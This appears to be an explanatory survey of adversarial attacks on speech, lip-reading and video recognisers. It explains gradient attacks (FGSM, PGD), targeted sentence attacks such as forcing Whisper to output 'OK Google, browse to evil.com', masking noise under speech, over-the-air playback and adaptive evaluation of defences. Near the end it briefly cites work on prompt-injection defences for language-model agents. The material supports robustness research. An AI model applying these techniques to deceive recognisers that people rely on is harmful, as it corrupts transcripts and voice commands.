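# Adversarial robustness of speech, lip-reading and video recognition models

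## Speech and video recognisers and the perturbations that mislead them

Speech recognisers are neural networks that turn recorded speech into text. Lip-reading models, also called visual speech recognition models, do the same from silent video of the speaker's mouth, and audiovisual recognisers use both sound and video. Video classifiers label what happens in a clip, such as a sport or a gesture. All of these networks have a weakness that became well known through image classifiers. Someone who knows how a network computes its answer can work out a small change to the input, called an adversarial perturbation, that makes the answer wrong while a person watching or listening notices little or nothing.

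How much this matters depends on what the output is for. *Lip Reading Sentences in the Wild* (Chung, Senior and colleagues, 2016) suggests using lip reading to dictate to a phone in a noisy place and to transcribe old silent films. *Advances and Challenges in Deep Lip Reading*, a survey by Oghbaie, Sabaghi and colleagues (2021), adds visual passwords, biometric identification and the analysis of CCTV footage for the police. A wrong word in a police transcript could do much more harm than one in a subtitle.

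When a speech recogniser controls a machine, its errors can cause the wrong physical action. Delimpasis, Moraiti and colleagues (2026), in *NAVIR*, built an audiovisual recogniser for noisy factories and connected it to a robot arm that carries out commands like "Put the green cube in the box". The system can only output sentences from a fixed list of legal commands, so a misread command becomes a different valid command rather than garbled text that the arm could reject. They tested the system against drill and engine noise, but not against an attacker.

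### From a clip of a mouth to a word

Most work on single words uses Lip Reading in the Wild (LRW), a collection of clips of more than 1,000 speakers from BBC news and talk programmes. Each clip lasts 29 frames, or 1.16 seconds, and is centred on one of 500 target words, usually with parts of the neighbouring words on either side. The training set has 488,766 clips, and the validation and test sets have 25,000 each.

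*Lipreading using Temporal Convolutional Networks* (Martinez, Ma and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that finds the speaker's face in each frame, aligns it to a standard position and crops a square of 96 by 96 pixels around the mouth. It also discards the colour, which made no apparent difference to accuracy. Training uses a random 88 by 88 window of that square, and testing normally uses the central one. The network therefore receives 29 × 88 × 88 brightness values per clip, a total of 224,576.

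The first layer is a 3D convolution, which slides a small grid of weights across its input and outputs a weighted sum at each position. In an ordinary image network the grid covers only height and width, but here it also spans time. It covers five frames of seven by seven pixels, so each output depends on a fifth of a second of movement. *Combining Residual Networks with LSTMs for Lipreading* (Stafylakis and Tzimiropoulos, 2017) introduced this front end, and in one of its comparisons, replacing a 2D first layer with a 3D one raised accuracy from 69.6% to 74.6%.

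The next stage is ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network with shortcuts that add each block's input to its output. It processes the 29 frames separately, then averages over the remaining picture positions to produce 512 numbers for each of the 29 frames.

The next stage combines the frames. One option is a pair of recurrent layers (gated recurrent units, or GRUs), which go through the 29 vectors in order, forwards and backwards, and update a running summary at each step. The other is a temporal convolutional network, which slides filters along the time axis and spaces the filter weights further apart in each successive block, so that later blocks span more of the clip. Martinez and colleagues gained a little accuracy by replacing GRUs with a temporal convolutional network, but *Learn an Effective Lip Reading Model without Pains* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2020) found GRUs slightly more accurate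 when the rest of the training recipe was held fixed.

Finally the network averages over time and computes 500 scores $z_1,\dots,z_{500}$, one per word. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{500}e^{z_j}}$$

The recogniser outputs the word with the highest probability. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss $J=-\log p_{\text{true}}$, which is small when the recogniser assigns the correct word a high probability. A video classifier typically ends the same way, with probabilities for actions instead of words.

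These models make mistakes even when nobody attacks them. Several sounds, such as "p" and "b", can share one mouth shape, or viseme. The 2017 model of Stafylakis and Tzimiropoulos output "benefits" for 18% of the test clips of "benefit", and "spent" for 26% of the clips of "spend". Small accidental changes to the input can also lower accuracy. Martinez and colleagues randomly deleted frames from the test clips of a GRU model trained only on full 29-frame clips. Its accuracy fell from 84.6% to 80.2% with one frame missing, and to 32.9% with five missing. Training on clips of varying length raised accuracy with five frames missing to 68.7%. Because the deletions were random, results like this give some indication of fragility but don't measure resistance to an attack.

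### Models that transcribe sentences

A sentence model can't have one output per possible sentence, and its training data usually includes a transcript but no record of when each letter occurs. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) handles the missing timing. At every time step, the network outputs a probability for each character and for an extra symbol, the blank. According to *3D Feature Pyramid Attention Module for Robust Visual Speech Recognition* (2018), LipNet, an early sentence-level lip-reader, has 28 outputs per step: 26 letters, a space and the CTC blank. Merging repeated characters and then deleting the blanks gives the text.

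Many different frame-by-frame sequences collapse to the same text this way. With three frames and the target "at", there are five: aat, att, a·t, at· and ·at, where the dot stands for the blank. CTC defines the probability of a text $\mathbf{y}$ as the sum over all such alignments $\pi$,

$$P(\mathbf{y}\mid\mathbf{x})=\sum_{\pi\in\mathcal{A}(\mathbf{y})}\;\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_t(\pi_t\mid\mathbf{x})$$

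where $\mathbf{x}$ is the clip, $T$ the number of time steps and $\mathcal{A}(\mathbf{y})$ the set of alignments that collapse to $\mathbf{y}$. The loss is $-\log P(\mathbf{y}\mid\mathbf{x})$. The sum is differentiable, so training can proceed without anyone marking where a letter begins.

The product in that formula multiplies the frames' probabilities as if the characters were independent of each other given the clip. Chung and colleagues regarded this as the main weakness of CTC and used an encoder-decoder model instead. An encoder turns the video (or the sound, or both) into a sequence of vectors. A decoder then produces the text one character at a time, and each character depends on the ones before it:

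$$P(\mathbf{y}\mid\mathbf{x})=\prod_{i}P(y_i\mid\mathbf{x},y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

At each step, an attention mechanism computes weights over the encoder's vectors so the decoder draws mostly on the relevant part of the clip. Without attention, Chung and colleagues' model got the first word or two right and then produced text with very little relation to the video.

Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, is an encoder-decoder model. *Robust LLM-based Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with Sparse Modality Alignment* (2026) feeds it a log-Mel spectrogram, which gives the energy in 80 frequency bands over 25-millisecond windows that start 10 milliseconds apart. One second of sound, sampled 16,000 times, becomes about 100 columns of 80 numbers. Some lip-reading systems also use Whisper. *Learning Visual Speech Representations via Cross-Modal Distillation and Joint Face-Lip Modeling* (Zhang, Wan and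 colleagues, 2026) trains a video network to predict coded versions of Whisper's internal features for the matching sound, then attaches a large language model as the decoder.

### How accurate lip-reading is

The usual score for sentences is the word error rate (WER). One finds the smallest number of word substitutions $S$, deletions $D$ and insertions $I$ that separates the model's output from the reference transcript, and divides by the number of words $N$ in the reference:

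$$\text{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

*AVSRBench* (Jain and Harte, 2026) includes real outputs that illustrate word error rate (WER). The reference transcript is "place blue in b 7 please". From the audio alone, AV-HuBERT output "place blew and be 7 please", which gets three of the six words wrong, a WER of 50%. From the video alone, it output "but it's blue and pizzaval bees". Both sentences contain "blue", but turning one into the other still takes six word edits, so the WER is 100%. Insertions can push the WER above 100%.

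That reference comes from GRID, the other dataset that recurs in the attack literature. GRID has 34 speakers (some studies use 33), each of whom recorded 1,000 three-second sentences in front of a plain background. Every sentence consists of a command, a colour, a preposition, a letter, a digit and an adverb, as in "set blue with H seven again". These positions have 4, 4, 4, 25, 10 and 4 options respectively, which makes 51 words and 64,000 possible sentences. LRS3, made from TED talks, is much closer to ordinary speech, and WildVSR is a harder test of whether models generalise beyond their training data.

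*LipGen* (Hao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reached 92.8% accuracy at lip-reading single words on the LRW dataset, using a model also trained on synthetic talking faces. Later that year, *InfoSyncNet* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported 92.0%. An early deep network for the same task reached 61.1% in 2016.

| Test | Input | Result on unperturbed clips | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRW, one word of 500 | Video | 92.8% accuracy | Hao and colleagues |
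| GRID, speakers also in the training set | Video | 1.83% WER (best published) | Delimpasis and colleagues |
| GRID, new speakers | Video | 9.7% WER (best published) | Delimpasis and colleagues |
| GRID, three models that never trained on it | Video | 66.5% to 116.4% WER | Jain and Harte |
| LRS3 | Video | 13.2% WER | Zhang and colleagues |
| LRS3, three audiovisual models with the picture removed | Sound | 0.7% to 2.0% WER | Jain and Harte |
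| WildVSR | Video | 34.3% WER | Zhang and colleagues |

The 13.2% on LRS3 is close to the best published figure, 12.8%, which came from a system trained on about twenty times as much data.

A model trained on GRID gets nearly everything right, while competent models that aren't trained on it get most of the words wrong, so I would not read the GRID rows as measures of lip-reading in general. They show the robustness of a model that only has to choose among 51 words in known positions. Even on open vocabulary, some of a model's skill comes from predicting language rather than reading lips. *The Lipreading Gap* (2026) compared models with human lip-readers on single words and found that most models beat the humans at recognising visemes, but that the models also relied on patterns from training, such as frequent word sequences and recurring combinations of syllables.

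### Perturbations and their size

Write the clip as $\mathbf{x}$, a long list of pixel values or sound samples, and the perturbation as $\boldsymbol{\delta}$, a list of the same length. The model receives $\mathbf{x}+\boldsymbol{\delta}$. The attacker must keep $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ within a budget, $\|\boldsymbol{\delta}\|\le\epsilon$, where the double bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring size. Two norms cover most of the literature:

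$$\|\boldsymbol{\delta}\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|\qquad\qquad\|\boldsymbol{\delta}\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2}$$

The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, while the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of all the changes together. For the mouth crop from LRW, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 255, changing each of the 224,576 values by 4 gives an L-infinity norm of 4 but an L2 norm of about 1,900. Changing one pixel in one frame from black to white makes both norms 255. An L-infinity budget of 4 therefore permits a faint pattern over the whole clip but rules out the conspicuous dot, while an L2 budget of 255 does the opposite. Readers need to know both the norm and the scale of the values to interpret an $\epsilon$.

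For sound, researchers often convert the largest change into decibels relative to the recording. Ma, Petridis and Pantic (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Audiovisual Speech Recognition*, use a common definition, which compares the peak of the perturbation with the peak of the clip:

$$\text{dB}_{\mathbf{x}}(\boldsymbol{\delta})=20\log_{10}\max_i|\delta_i|-20\log_{10}\max_i|x_i|$$

A perturbation with a hundredth of the clip's peak amplitude is at −40 dB, and each halving of its amplitude lowers that by about 6 dB. The word-recognition attacks of Ma and colleagues ranged from roughly −19 dB (about 11% of the peak) to −31 dB (under 3%). The measure compares only peaks, so it gives the same value whether the noise falls under a loud vowel or in a pause, where a listener is much more likely to hear it.

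None of these numbers measures what people notice. Ma and colleagues judged the visual noise imperceptible on LRW even at their largest pixel budget, 16, but they dropped that budget on GRID because it made the changes very visible, especially when the attack had to produce an exact sentence.

### How an attacker computes a perturbation

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model's output is wrong in any way. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs the word, label or sentence that the attacker chose. The survey *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines the untargeted attack as finding the perturbation $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ that maximises the loss on the correct answer, and the targeted attack as finding the $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ that minimises the loss on the attacker's chosen answer.

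Both depend on gradients. Every stage from the 3D convolution to the softmax is a differentiable function, so the calculation that tells a developer how to change each weight can also tell an attacker how to change each pixel. Let $\mathbf{g}=\nabla_{\mathbf{x}}J(f(\mathbf{x}),y)$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, where $f$ is the model and $y$ the correct label. For a small perturbation,

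$$J(f(\mathbf{x}+\boldsymbol{\delta}),y)\approx J(f(\mathbf{x}),y)+\sum_i g_i\delta_i$$

If no $\delta_i$ may exceed $\epsilon$ in size, the sum is largest when each one equals $\epsilon$ with the sign of $g_i$. That choice is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

$$\mathbf{x}^{\text{adv}}=\mathbf{x}+\epsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_{\mathbf{x}}J(f(\mathbf{x}),y)\big)$$

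According to the approximation, the loss rises by $\epsilon\sum_i|g_i|$. Each term is tiny, but a word clip has 224,576 of them and they all increase the loss, which is a large part of why changes too small to see can change the output so much.

The approximation is only good near $\mathbf{x}$, and one full-sized step may land somewhere the gradient no longer describes. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

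$$\mathbf{x}_0=\mathbf{x},\qquad\mathbf{x}_{n+1}=\text{Clip}_{\mathbf{x},\epsilon}\big\{\mathbf{x}_n+\alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_{\mathbf{x}}J(f(\mathbf{x}_n),y)\big)\big\}$$

The clipping puts every value back within $\epsilon$ of the original. Projected gradient descent (PGD) generalises this. After each step it projects the result onto the set of inputs that the budget permits:

$$\mathbf{x}_{n+1}=\Pi_{\mathbf{x},\epsilon}\big\{\mathbf{x}_n+\alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_{\mathbf{x}}J(f(\mathbf{x}_n),y)\big)\big\}$$

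For the L-infinity norm, the projection $\Pi$ is the same clipping as before. For the L2 norm, it shrinks $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ to length $\epsilon$ if $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ is longer than that, and the step usually follows the gradient, scaled to a fixed length, instead of its signs. PGD normally starts from a random point within the budget, and a careful evaluator runs it from several because an attack from a single starting point may fail. Adversarial training, a defence, runs the same maximisation inside the training loop.

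In practice, attacks that take several steps are much stronger than those that take one. Ma and colleagues perturbed the sound and video together to attack an audiovisual word recogniser on LRW. The video half of the model is similar to the lip-reader above, but the result isn't a test of lip-reading alone. The model's accuracy on clean clips was 97.2%. FGSM reduced it to 38.3% at the smallest budgets and 10.4% at the largest, while BIM, with between five and twenty steps, reduced it to 0.07% or less at every budget. BIM also altered the video less, with an L2 distortion of 1.66 against 3.46 for FGSM at the largest budgets. FGSM alone is therefore a weak test of a defence.

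For a targeted attack on a transcriber, the problem becomes

$$\min_{\boldsymbol{\delta}}\;J\big(f(\mathbf{x}+\boldsymbol{\delta}),z\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\boldsymbol{\delta}\|\le\epsilon$$

where $z$ is the attacker's sentence and $J$ can be the CTC loss. The steps now go down the gradient and not up. This usually takes more work: the GRID attacks of Ma and colleagues ran for 800 iterations and tightened the budget along the way.

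All of this assumes a white-box attacker, who has the model's architecture and weights and can compute $\mathbf{g}$ directly. A black-box attacker, who has neither, can send the system many slightly different inputs and infer from the outputs which direction helps, or compute a perturbation on another model that may also work on the target. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge. Commercial transcription services are black boxes to most people, but many research models have public weights, which give anyone who downloads them white-box access. White-box tests are also more informative for judging a defence, since a defence may withstand a less informed attacker only because that attacker lacks knowledge of the system. When a defence is in place, the attack must also be adaptive, meaning that it takes the defence into account.

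### When does an attack count as a success?

For a classifier with 500 words the answer is simple. For sentences it isn't, and published success rates depend a lot on the choice.

In an invented example that follows the GRID grammar, the speaker says "place red at b 7 now", and the attacker wants the transcript "place red at p 2 soon". After the attack, the model outputs "place red at p 7 now".

The output differs from what the speaker said in one word out of six, a word error rate (WER) of 17%. The attack therefore succeeded as an untargeted attack, which only needs the output to be wrong. It failed as a targeted attack because the output differs from the attacker's chosen sentence in two words out of six, a WER of 33%.

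Ma and colleagues also use a looser standard, counting an attack as "partially targeted" when the WER against the attacker's sentence is below 50%. The same output meets this standard, but a single changed letter is enough to do so because the original sentence already shares three of its six words with the target. With a sound budget of 512 and a pixel budget of 8, 94% of the attacks met the partial standard and 36% produced the exact sentence. With the smallest budgets, the figures were 42% and 2%.

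The untargeted standard has the opposite problem, because an evaluator who looks only at the attacked clip can credit the attacker with a mistake the model might have made anyway. In the example, the model wrote "p" for "b", a confusion that lip-readers also make on clean video. An untargeted success rate, or a WER under attack, therefore needs the clean figure next to it. The model of Zhang and colleagues has a WER of 34.3% on clean WildVSR video, so a large share of the sentences would count as successful attacks with no perturbation.

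## How attacking a sequence differs from attacking an image

Speech and lip-reading models differ from image classifiers in ways that mostly constrain attackers who lack access to the model or have to act on live speech. These differences do much less to stop someone who can edit the file and compute gradients. Researchers have often expected the sequence models to be harder to attack, usually for reasons that are all true in some sense: a perturbation has to work across time, a lip-reader uses only a small part of the picture, and a targeted sentence needs many correct outputs in the right order. Houdini, the leading targeted attack on speech recognition before 2018, could only reach phrases that sounded like the original. Its developers concluded that targeted attacks "seem to be much more challenging" on speech than on images, as Carlini and Wagner recount in *Audio Adversarial Examples*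 (2018).

### Working across time

An LRW clip has 224,576 pixel values, or 7,744 for each of its 29 frames. If the budget lets the attacker change each of $N$ values by at most $\epsilon$, the largest possible L2 change is

$$\|\boldsymbol{\delta}\|_2=\epsilon\sqrt{N}$$

The limit for the whole clip is $\sqrt{29}$, or about 5.4, times the limit for one frame. The matching 1.16 seconds of sound, at 16,000 samples per second, holds 18,560 values.

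The calculation gives the size of the permitted change but not the model's response to it, so it doesn't show that a video model is easier to attack than an image model. Suppose a video model scores each of its 29 frames with the same image network and then averages the scores. If the frames are similar and the perturbation is small, changing all of them within the per-pixel budget shifts the average about as far as the same attack would shift the score of one image. If the budget is instead a fixed L2 length, the attacker has to spread it over 29 frames, and the shift is 5.4 times smaller. So the same model looks either as vulnerable as an image classifier or considerably less vulnerable, depending on the norm.

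Real lip-reading models mix the frames in recurrent or convolutional layers before they average, and training determines how strongly the output depends on each frame. An evaluator therefore has to run the attack to find out how vulnerable a model is. The number of input values doesn't reliably show this. The sound has about a twelfth as many values as the video, yet attackers have made speech recognisers output whole sentences of their choice.

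Time is also less of an obstacle than it may seem, because an attacker can compute the gradient for every frame at once. Carlini and Wagner optimised the whole recording together, whereas earlier work on hidden voice commands built audio one frame at a time. An attacker can even exploit time, and Wen and colleagues list one attack that does so, the temporal invariance attack on audio-visual models.

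The recurrent layers do make single-step targeted attacks harder. When Carlini and Wagner tried a single FGSM step towards a chosen sentence, the loss fell at first but levelled off far too high for the attack to succeed. They attribute this to the conversion of sound into frequency features and to the many rounds of recurrent computation, which make FGSM's linear approximation fail sooner. FGSM could still cause untargeted errors, and an attacker can overcome the problem by taking many steps.

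### The size of the mouth

A mouth that fills a square of 96 by 96 pixels takes up 0.4% of a full-HD frame. The lip-reader crops the frame to that square before passing it to the network, so an attacker who edits the cropped clip has thousands of relevant pixels in every frame.

The small region is a bigger problem for an attacker who has to change the original video, because the perturbation must then survive face alignment and cropping. It is a bigger problem still for one who has to change what a camera records. The small region doesn't prevent attacks, since researchers have fooled word-level lip-readers by altering the video alone, but it is less clear whether it makes them harder. A proper test would train the same network on crops of different sizes and attack each version with the same budget.

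### Forcing a whole sentence

A targeted attack on LRW has to produce one of 500 words. GRID allows 64,000 sentences, and *Watch What You Pretrain For* (Olivier, Abdullah and Raj, 2022) estimates that there are about $10^{26}$ five-word English sequences. Targeted attacks on open-vocabulary speech can still succeed, so difficulty does not simply grow with the number of possible outputs.

Carlini and Wagner tested this on DeepSpeech, a recurrent speech recogniser trained with CTC. They took the first 100 test clips of Common Voice, a public collection of recorded speech, and chose ten incorrect transcripts at random for each. With $z$ as the chosen transcript, their attack solved

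$$\min_{\boldsymbol{\delta}}\;\|\boldsymbol{\delta}\|_2^2+c\,J\big(f(\mathbf{x}+\boldsymbol{\delta}),z\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\text{dB}_{\mathbf{x}}(\boldsymbol{\delta})\le\tau$$

where $J$ is the CTC loss and $c$ sets how much weight it gets. Each time the attack succeeded, they lowered the loudness limit $\tau$ and continued. Only an exact match counted, and all 1,000 attacks succeeded, at a mean level of −31 dB, or about 3% of the clip's peak.

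The 100% success rate was measured with a limit that started high and came down as far as each clip allowed, not with a fixed budget. 95% of the perturbations fell between −15 dB (18% of the peak) and −45 dB (0.6%), so a cap of −31 dB on every clip would have ruled out many of the successes. The result still shows that an attack can make the model output an exact target sentence, often with quiet noise.

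Carlini and Wagner also found that each extra character in the target text required a perturbation about 0.1 dB louder, so 40 more characters would raise its amplitude by a factor of about 1.6. Each character multiplies the number of possible texts but raises the amplitude by only about 1%. Longer recordings were easier to attack, because they contain more sounds, and the attacker can keep the useful ones and suppress the rest. The effects of longer text and longer recordings seemed to roughly cancel, though Carlini and Wagner couldn't confirm this statistically.

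CTC also helps the attacker because many alignments give the same text, so no character has to fall on a particular frame. DeepSpeech outputs at most one character per frame, or 50 characters per second. When Carlini and Wagner chose target text at that maximum rate, which leaves only one alignment, the attack still worked but needed a much louder perturbation.

| What DeepSpeech had to output | Level of the perturbation | Share of the clip's peak |
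|---|---|---|
| Nothing, from speech | Below −45 dB | Under 0.6% |
| A chosen phrase, simple decoder only | −38 dB on average | 1.3% |
| A chosen phrase | −31 dB on average | 2.8% |
| A chosen phrase, from classical music | −20 dB on average | 10% |
| 50 characters per second | −18 dB on average | 13% |

The −38 dB figure comes from a change to the loss. CTC loss keeps falling as the attack strengthens characters that are already correct. Carlini and Wagner replaced it with a loss that reaches zero at each frame once the wanted character has the highest score. The quieter perturbations worked reliably only against a greedy decoder, which takes the most likely character at every frame. A beam-search decoder compares many candidate texts, and its output often moved towards the target without matching it. An attack that only just succeeds can fail when a detail of the system changes, so some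 defences look stronger than they are if the attacker hasn't allowed for that detail.

Whisper's decoder produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, found the first token especially hard to change, and doubled its weight in the loss. Their attack then produced the exact sentence "OK Google, browse to evil.com" on 53% to 100% of clips, depending on the version of Whisper. They used 17 clips per version, so each clip changes the rate by about six percentage points. The larger multilingual models also needed louder noise.

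An attacker can even exploit the order of the outputs. *GhostPrefix* (2026) describes an attack that makes a recogniser output a fixed transcript followed by the token that ends transcription. Decoding then stops, so the model never transcribes the rest of the speech.

Access to gradients may matter more than the length of the target. In *Did you hear that?*, Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018) attacked a classifier of single spoken commands, such as "yes" and "stop", using only its output probabilities and not its architecture or weights. Their search changed only the eight least significant bits of some audio samples and stopped after 500 rounds. It produced the chosen word in 87% of cases, a lower rate than Carlini and Wagner achieved on full phrases with gradients. The two attacks also had different noise limits, so the comparison is loose.

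### Which sentences are easy to reach

Carlini and Wagner found that the easiest attack was to make a model transcribe speech as silence. Removing speech from a transcript can do as much damage as replacing it when someone relies on the transcript for moderation or record-keeping. *Muting Whisper* (2024) pursued the same aim with one reusable sound, tested it on eight Whisper models, and counted an attack as successful only if the transcript was empty.

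Plausible English also seems easier for an attacker to produce, at least when the recogniser favours it. Olivier and colleagues ran attacks with and without a language model that corrects the recogniser's output towards likely word sequences. The language model improved transcripts of clean audio, but it also raised the success of targeted attacks, measured as the share of target words transcribed correctly, by 8 to 17 percentage points. The targets were real sentences from audiobooks, so the language model corrected errors in the attacker's text as it does in ordinary transcripts. They didn't compare these with ungrammatical targets, which would be the direct test.

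A perturbation computed on a substitute model is less likely to transfer to the intended model when the target output is demanding. Olivier and colleagues trained five small speech recognisers that differed only in their random starting point, then used an attack to add "But" to the start of the correct transcript. The attack worked on at least 96% of clips for the model it was computed on, and on an average of 18% for the others. An earlier study with full-sentence targets had found no transfer. Olivier and colleagues found the same pattern in images. As the attack had to make an image classifier rank more classes in a chosen order, white-box success stayed above 95%, while success on a second model fell from over 30% to about 10%, the level of chance. The difficulty therefore comes from how much of the output the attacker specifies, and it can also arise with still images.

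Even this protection is weaker in some modern recognisers. Self-supervised models first learn by predicting hidden parts of unlabelled recordings, which appears to lead them to similar features. Perturbations computed on two such models made six others, all trained on the same kind of audiobook data, output 50% to 81% of the target's words correctly. The figure was below 8% for four models without that pretraining.

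*TransferBreaker* (2026) points out that a recogniser that kept the correct transcript under every permitted perturbation would also block every targeted attack. Defenders therefore don't need to guess which sentence an attacker will want.

### Speech that nobody has spoken yet

Someone attacking a live conversation has to prepare the perturbation before hearing the words it will cover. Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, tried to get around this with a language model. Their system transcribes the first one to four seconds of speech and has Llama 3 8B predict up to 15 further tokens. A trained generator then combines the sound with the text to produce noise for a three-second window. The attack is untargeted, so it gives no evidence about which sentences an attacker could make the speech recognizer output.

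They measured the noise by its signal-to-noise ratio, which compares energy over the whole segment instead of the peaks:

$$\text{SNR}=20\log_{10}\frac{\|\mathbf{x}\|_2}{\|\boldsymbol{\delta}\|_2}$$

At 20 dB, the perturbation's L2 norm is a tenth of the speech's. On Wav2Vec 2.0, a self-supervised speech recogniser, the attack raised the word error rate from 2% to 35.6%, while the same generator without text raised it to 15.2%.

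That headline figure is for an attack with no delay between listening and playing the noise, but the pipeline took 0.6 seconds on average. Averaged over the four listening times, the predicted text improved the attack by 12 percentage points at zero delay, and by only two or three points at delays of half a second and one second. The gain may not come from the prediction itself, because the best result fell from 35.6% to 23.5% when Xie and colleagues replaced the predicted words with the recogniser's own transcript of the coming speech.

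Xie and colleagues' comparison with an attacker who knows everything also needs caution. PGD with the full recording reached only 17.0% in the same setting. Olivier and Raj used PGD to raise another recogniser's WER to 75.9% with a much quieter perturbation (35 dB), although they could alter the whole recording. An attacker with full information could therefore probably do better than 17.0%. Xie and colleagues' live attack also had almost no effect on Whisper-small.

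### Hiding noise under speech

The perturbations of Carlini and Wagner were quiet, but people could hear many of them. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, used auditory masking, the effect by which a loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible. For each short window of speech they computed a threshold $\theta_{\mathbf{x}}(k)$, the level below which the speech hides any added sound in frequency band $k$. Their loss has two parts:

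$$J\big(f(\mathbf{x}+\boldsymbol{\delta}),z\big)+\alpha\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\{\bar p_{\boldsymbol{\delta}}(k)-\theta_{\mathbf{x}}(k),\,0\}$$

Here $\bar p_{\boldsymbol{\delta}}(k)$ is the perturbation's level in band $k$, $K$ is the number of bands, and $\alpha$ is the weight on staying inaudible. The second part penalises only sound above the threshold. Optimising both parts from the start proved difficult, so Qin and colleagues first found a small perturbation that produced the sentence, then removed the limit on its amplitude and lowered it below the threshold.

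Researchers attacked Lingvo, an encoder-decoder speech recogniser, using 1,000 clips from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. They chose target transcripts about as long as the originals, and every attack produced its target exactly. On clean speech, Lingvo transcribed only 58.6% of sentences without error.

In a listening study, participants reported background noise in 19% of clean clips, 23% of the masked attacks and 66% of attacks made with Carlini and Wagner's method. When they heard a clean clip and its masked version together, however, they picked the clean one as more natural 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

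Since the final stage does not limit amplitude, these perturbations can exceed an L-infinity budget without listeners noticing. A defence that works within such a budget may therefore fail against them.

### Loudspeakers, cameras and compression

In most attacks so far, the attacker gives the recogniser an altered file. This is a realistic threat for uploads, where Olivier and Raj give the example of someone who evades a platform's speech filter or makes harmless speech trigger it. But sound from a loudspeaker also picks up echoes, room noise and microphone distortion, and Carlini and Wagner's perturbations stopped working when played aloud.

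Qin and colleagues tried to make attacks that work across different echoes by optimising them over many simulated rooms. In new simulated rooms, the ordinary and masked attacks both succeeded 0% of the time. The attacks built for rooms succeeded 63% to 65% of the time, but every listener heard noise in them. Adding masking lowered the success rate to about 50%, and 83% of listeners still heard noise, compared with 6% for clean clips. These attacks did not fully work through a real loudspeaker.

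*Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) tested physical playback with a portable speaker and a laptop microphone, recording each attack ten times. With every step for handling acoustic distortion switched on, 10,000 iterations took just over two days. At that speed, an attacker could prepare a recording in advance but couldn't respond to a live speaker.

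Attacks on images, like attacks on sequences, weaken outside the computer. Qin and colleagues note that attacks on photographed images need more than 16 times as much distortion as digital ones. Compression also calls for larger perturbations. Carlini and Wagner had to make theirs about 15 dB louder, more than five times the amplitude, to survive MP3 encoding.

For lip-reading, filming introduces changes in lighting, focus and head position, and video compression discards much of the faint detail that a per-pixel attack relies on. Ma and colleagues added their perturbations to the clips digitally, so their success rates don't apply to a filmed speaker. The results for sound suggest that an attacker could recover some of the lost success by planning for these distortions, but the change would be more visible.

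## What a defence must withstand to count as robust

Converting recordings to MP3 would look like a good defence against Carlini and Wagner's ordinary perturbations, but a much worse one against the louder perturbations they built to survive MP3. Testing with the louder ones is an adaptive attack, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines as an attack constructed after the defender has fixed every detail of the defence. The attacker may use anything they know about the defence and is restricted only by the threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change.

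### Adaptive, stronger and transferred attacks

Suppose a defender puts a step $g$, such as compression or noise removal, in front of a recogniser $f$. The deployed system computes $f(g(\mathbf{x}))$. An attacker who overlooks $g$ solves the first of these problems, while an adaptive attacker solves the second:

$$\max_{\|\boldsymbol{\delta}\|\le\epsilon}J\big(f(\mathbf{x}+\boldsymbol{\delta}),y\big)\qquad\qquad\max_{\|\boldsymbol{\delta}\|\le\epsilon}J\big(f(g(\mathbf{x}+\boldsymbol{\delta})),y\big)$$

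Running the first attack for 4,000 steps instead of 40 makes it stronger but not adaptive, because the extra steps still optimise against $f$ rather than the defended system. The attack is in effect transferred from $f$ to the defended system. An adaptive evaluation can still use transfer if the evaluator chooses it because the defended system gives poor gradients.

Knowing the defence is also separate from having the model's weights. *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) tested systems that identify who is speaking under all four combinations of white-box or black-box access to the model, with or without knowledge of the defence. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), on language models that operate websites, gives its adaptive attacker ten rounds of queries and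 the defence's inputs, prompts and decision rules, but no weights or gradients. Calling an attack "adaptive" therefore doesn't specify how much access the attacker had.

### Why the attack must include the defence

Robust accuracy is the share of clips that the system gets right under every permitted perturbation. Nobody can try them all, so an evaluator runs an attack and counts the clips that the system still gets right. The attack may miss perturbations that cause errors, so the measured accuracy is always at least as high as the true one. An attacker who knows nothing about the defence may miss many of them, and the measured accuracy can then be much higher than the true one.

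Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that robustness shouldn't depend on keeping the defence secret. They cite Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure when its opponents know how it works. They allow small secrets that work like encryption keys, provided the defender can replace them easily and an attacker can't extract them by querying the system. Fresh random numbers for each run qualify, but a fixed random vector added to the network's output doesn't, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), on Google's language model, likewise expects attackers who know a deployed defence to optimise against it, and treats non-adaptive tests as a baseline.

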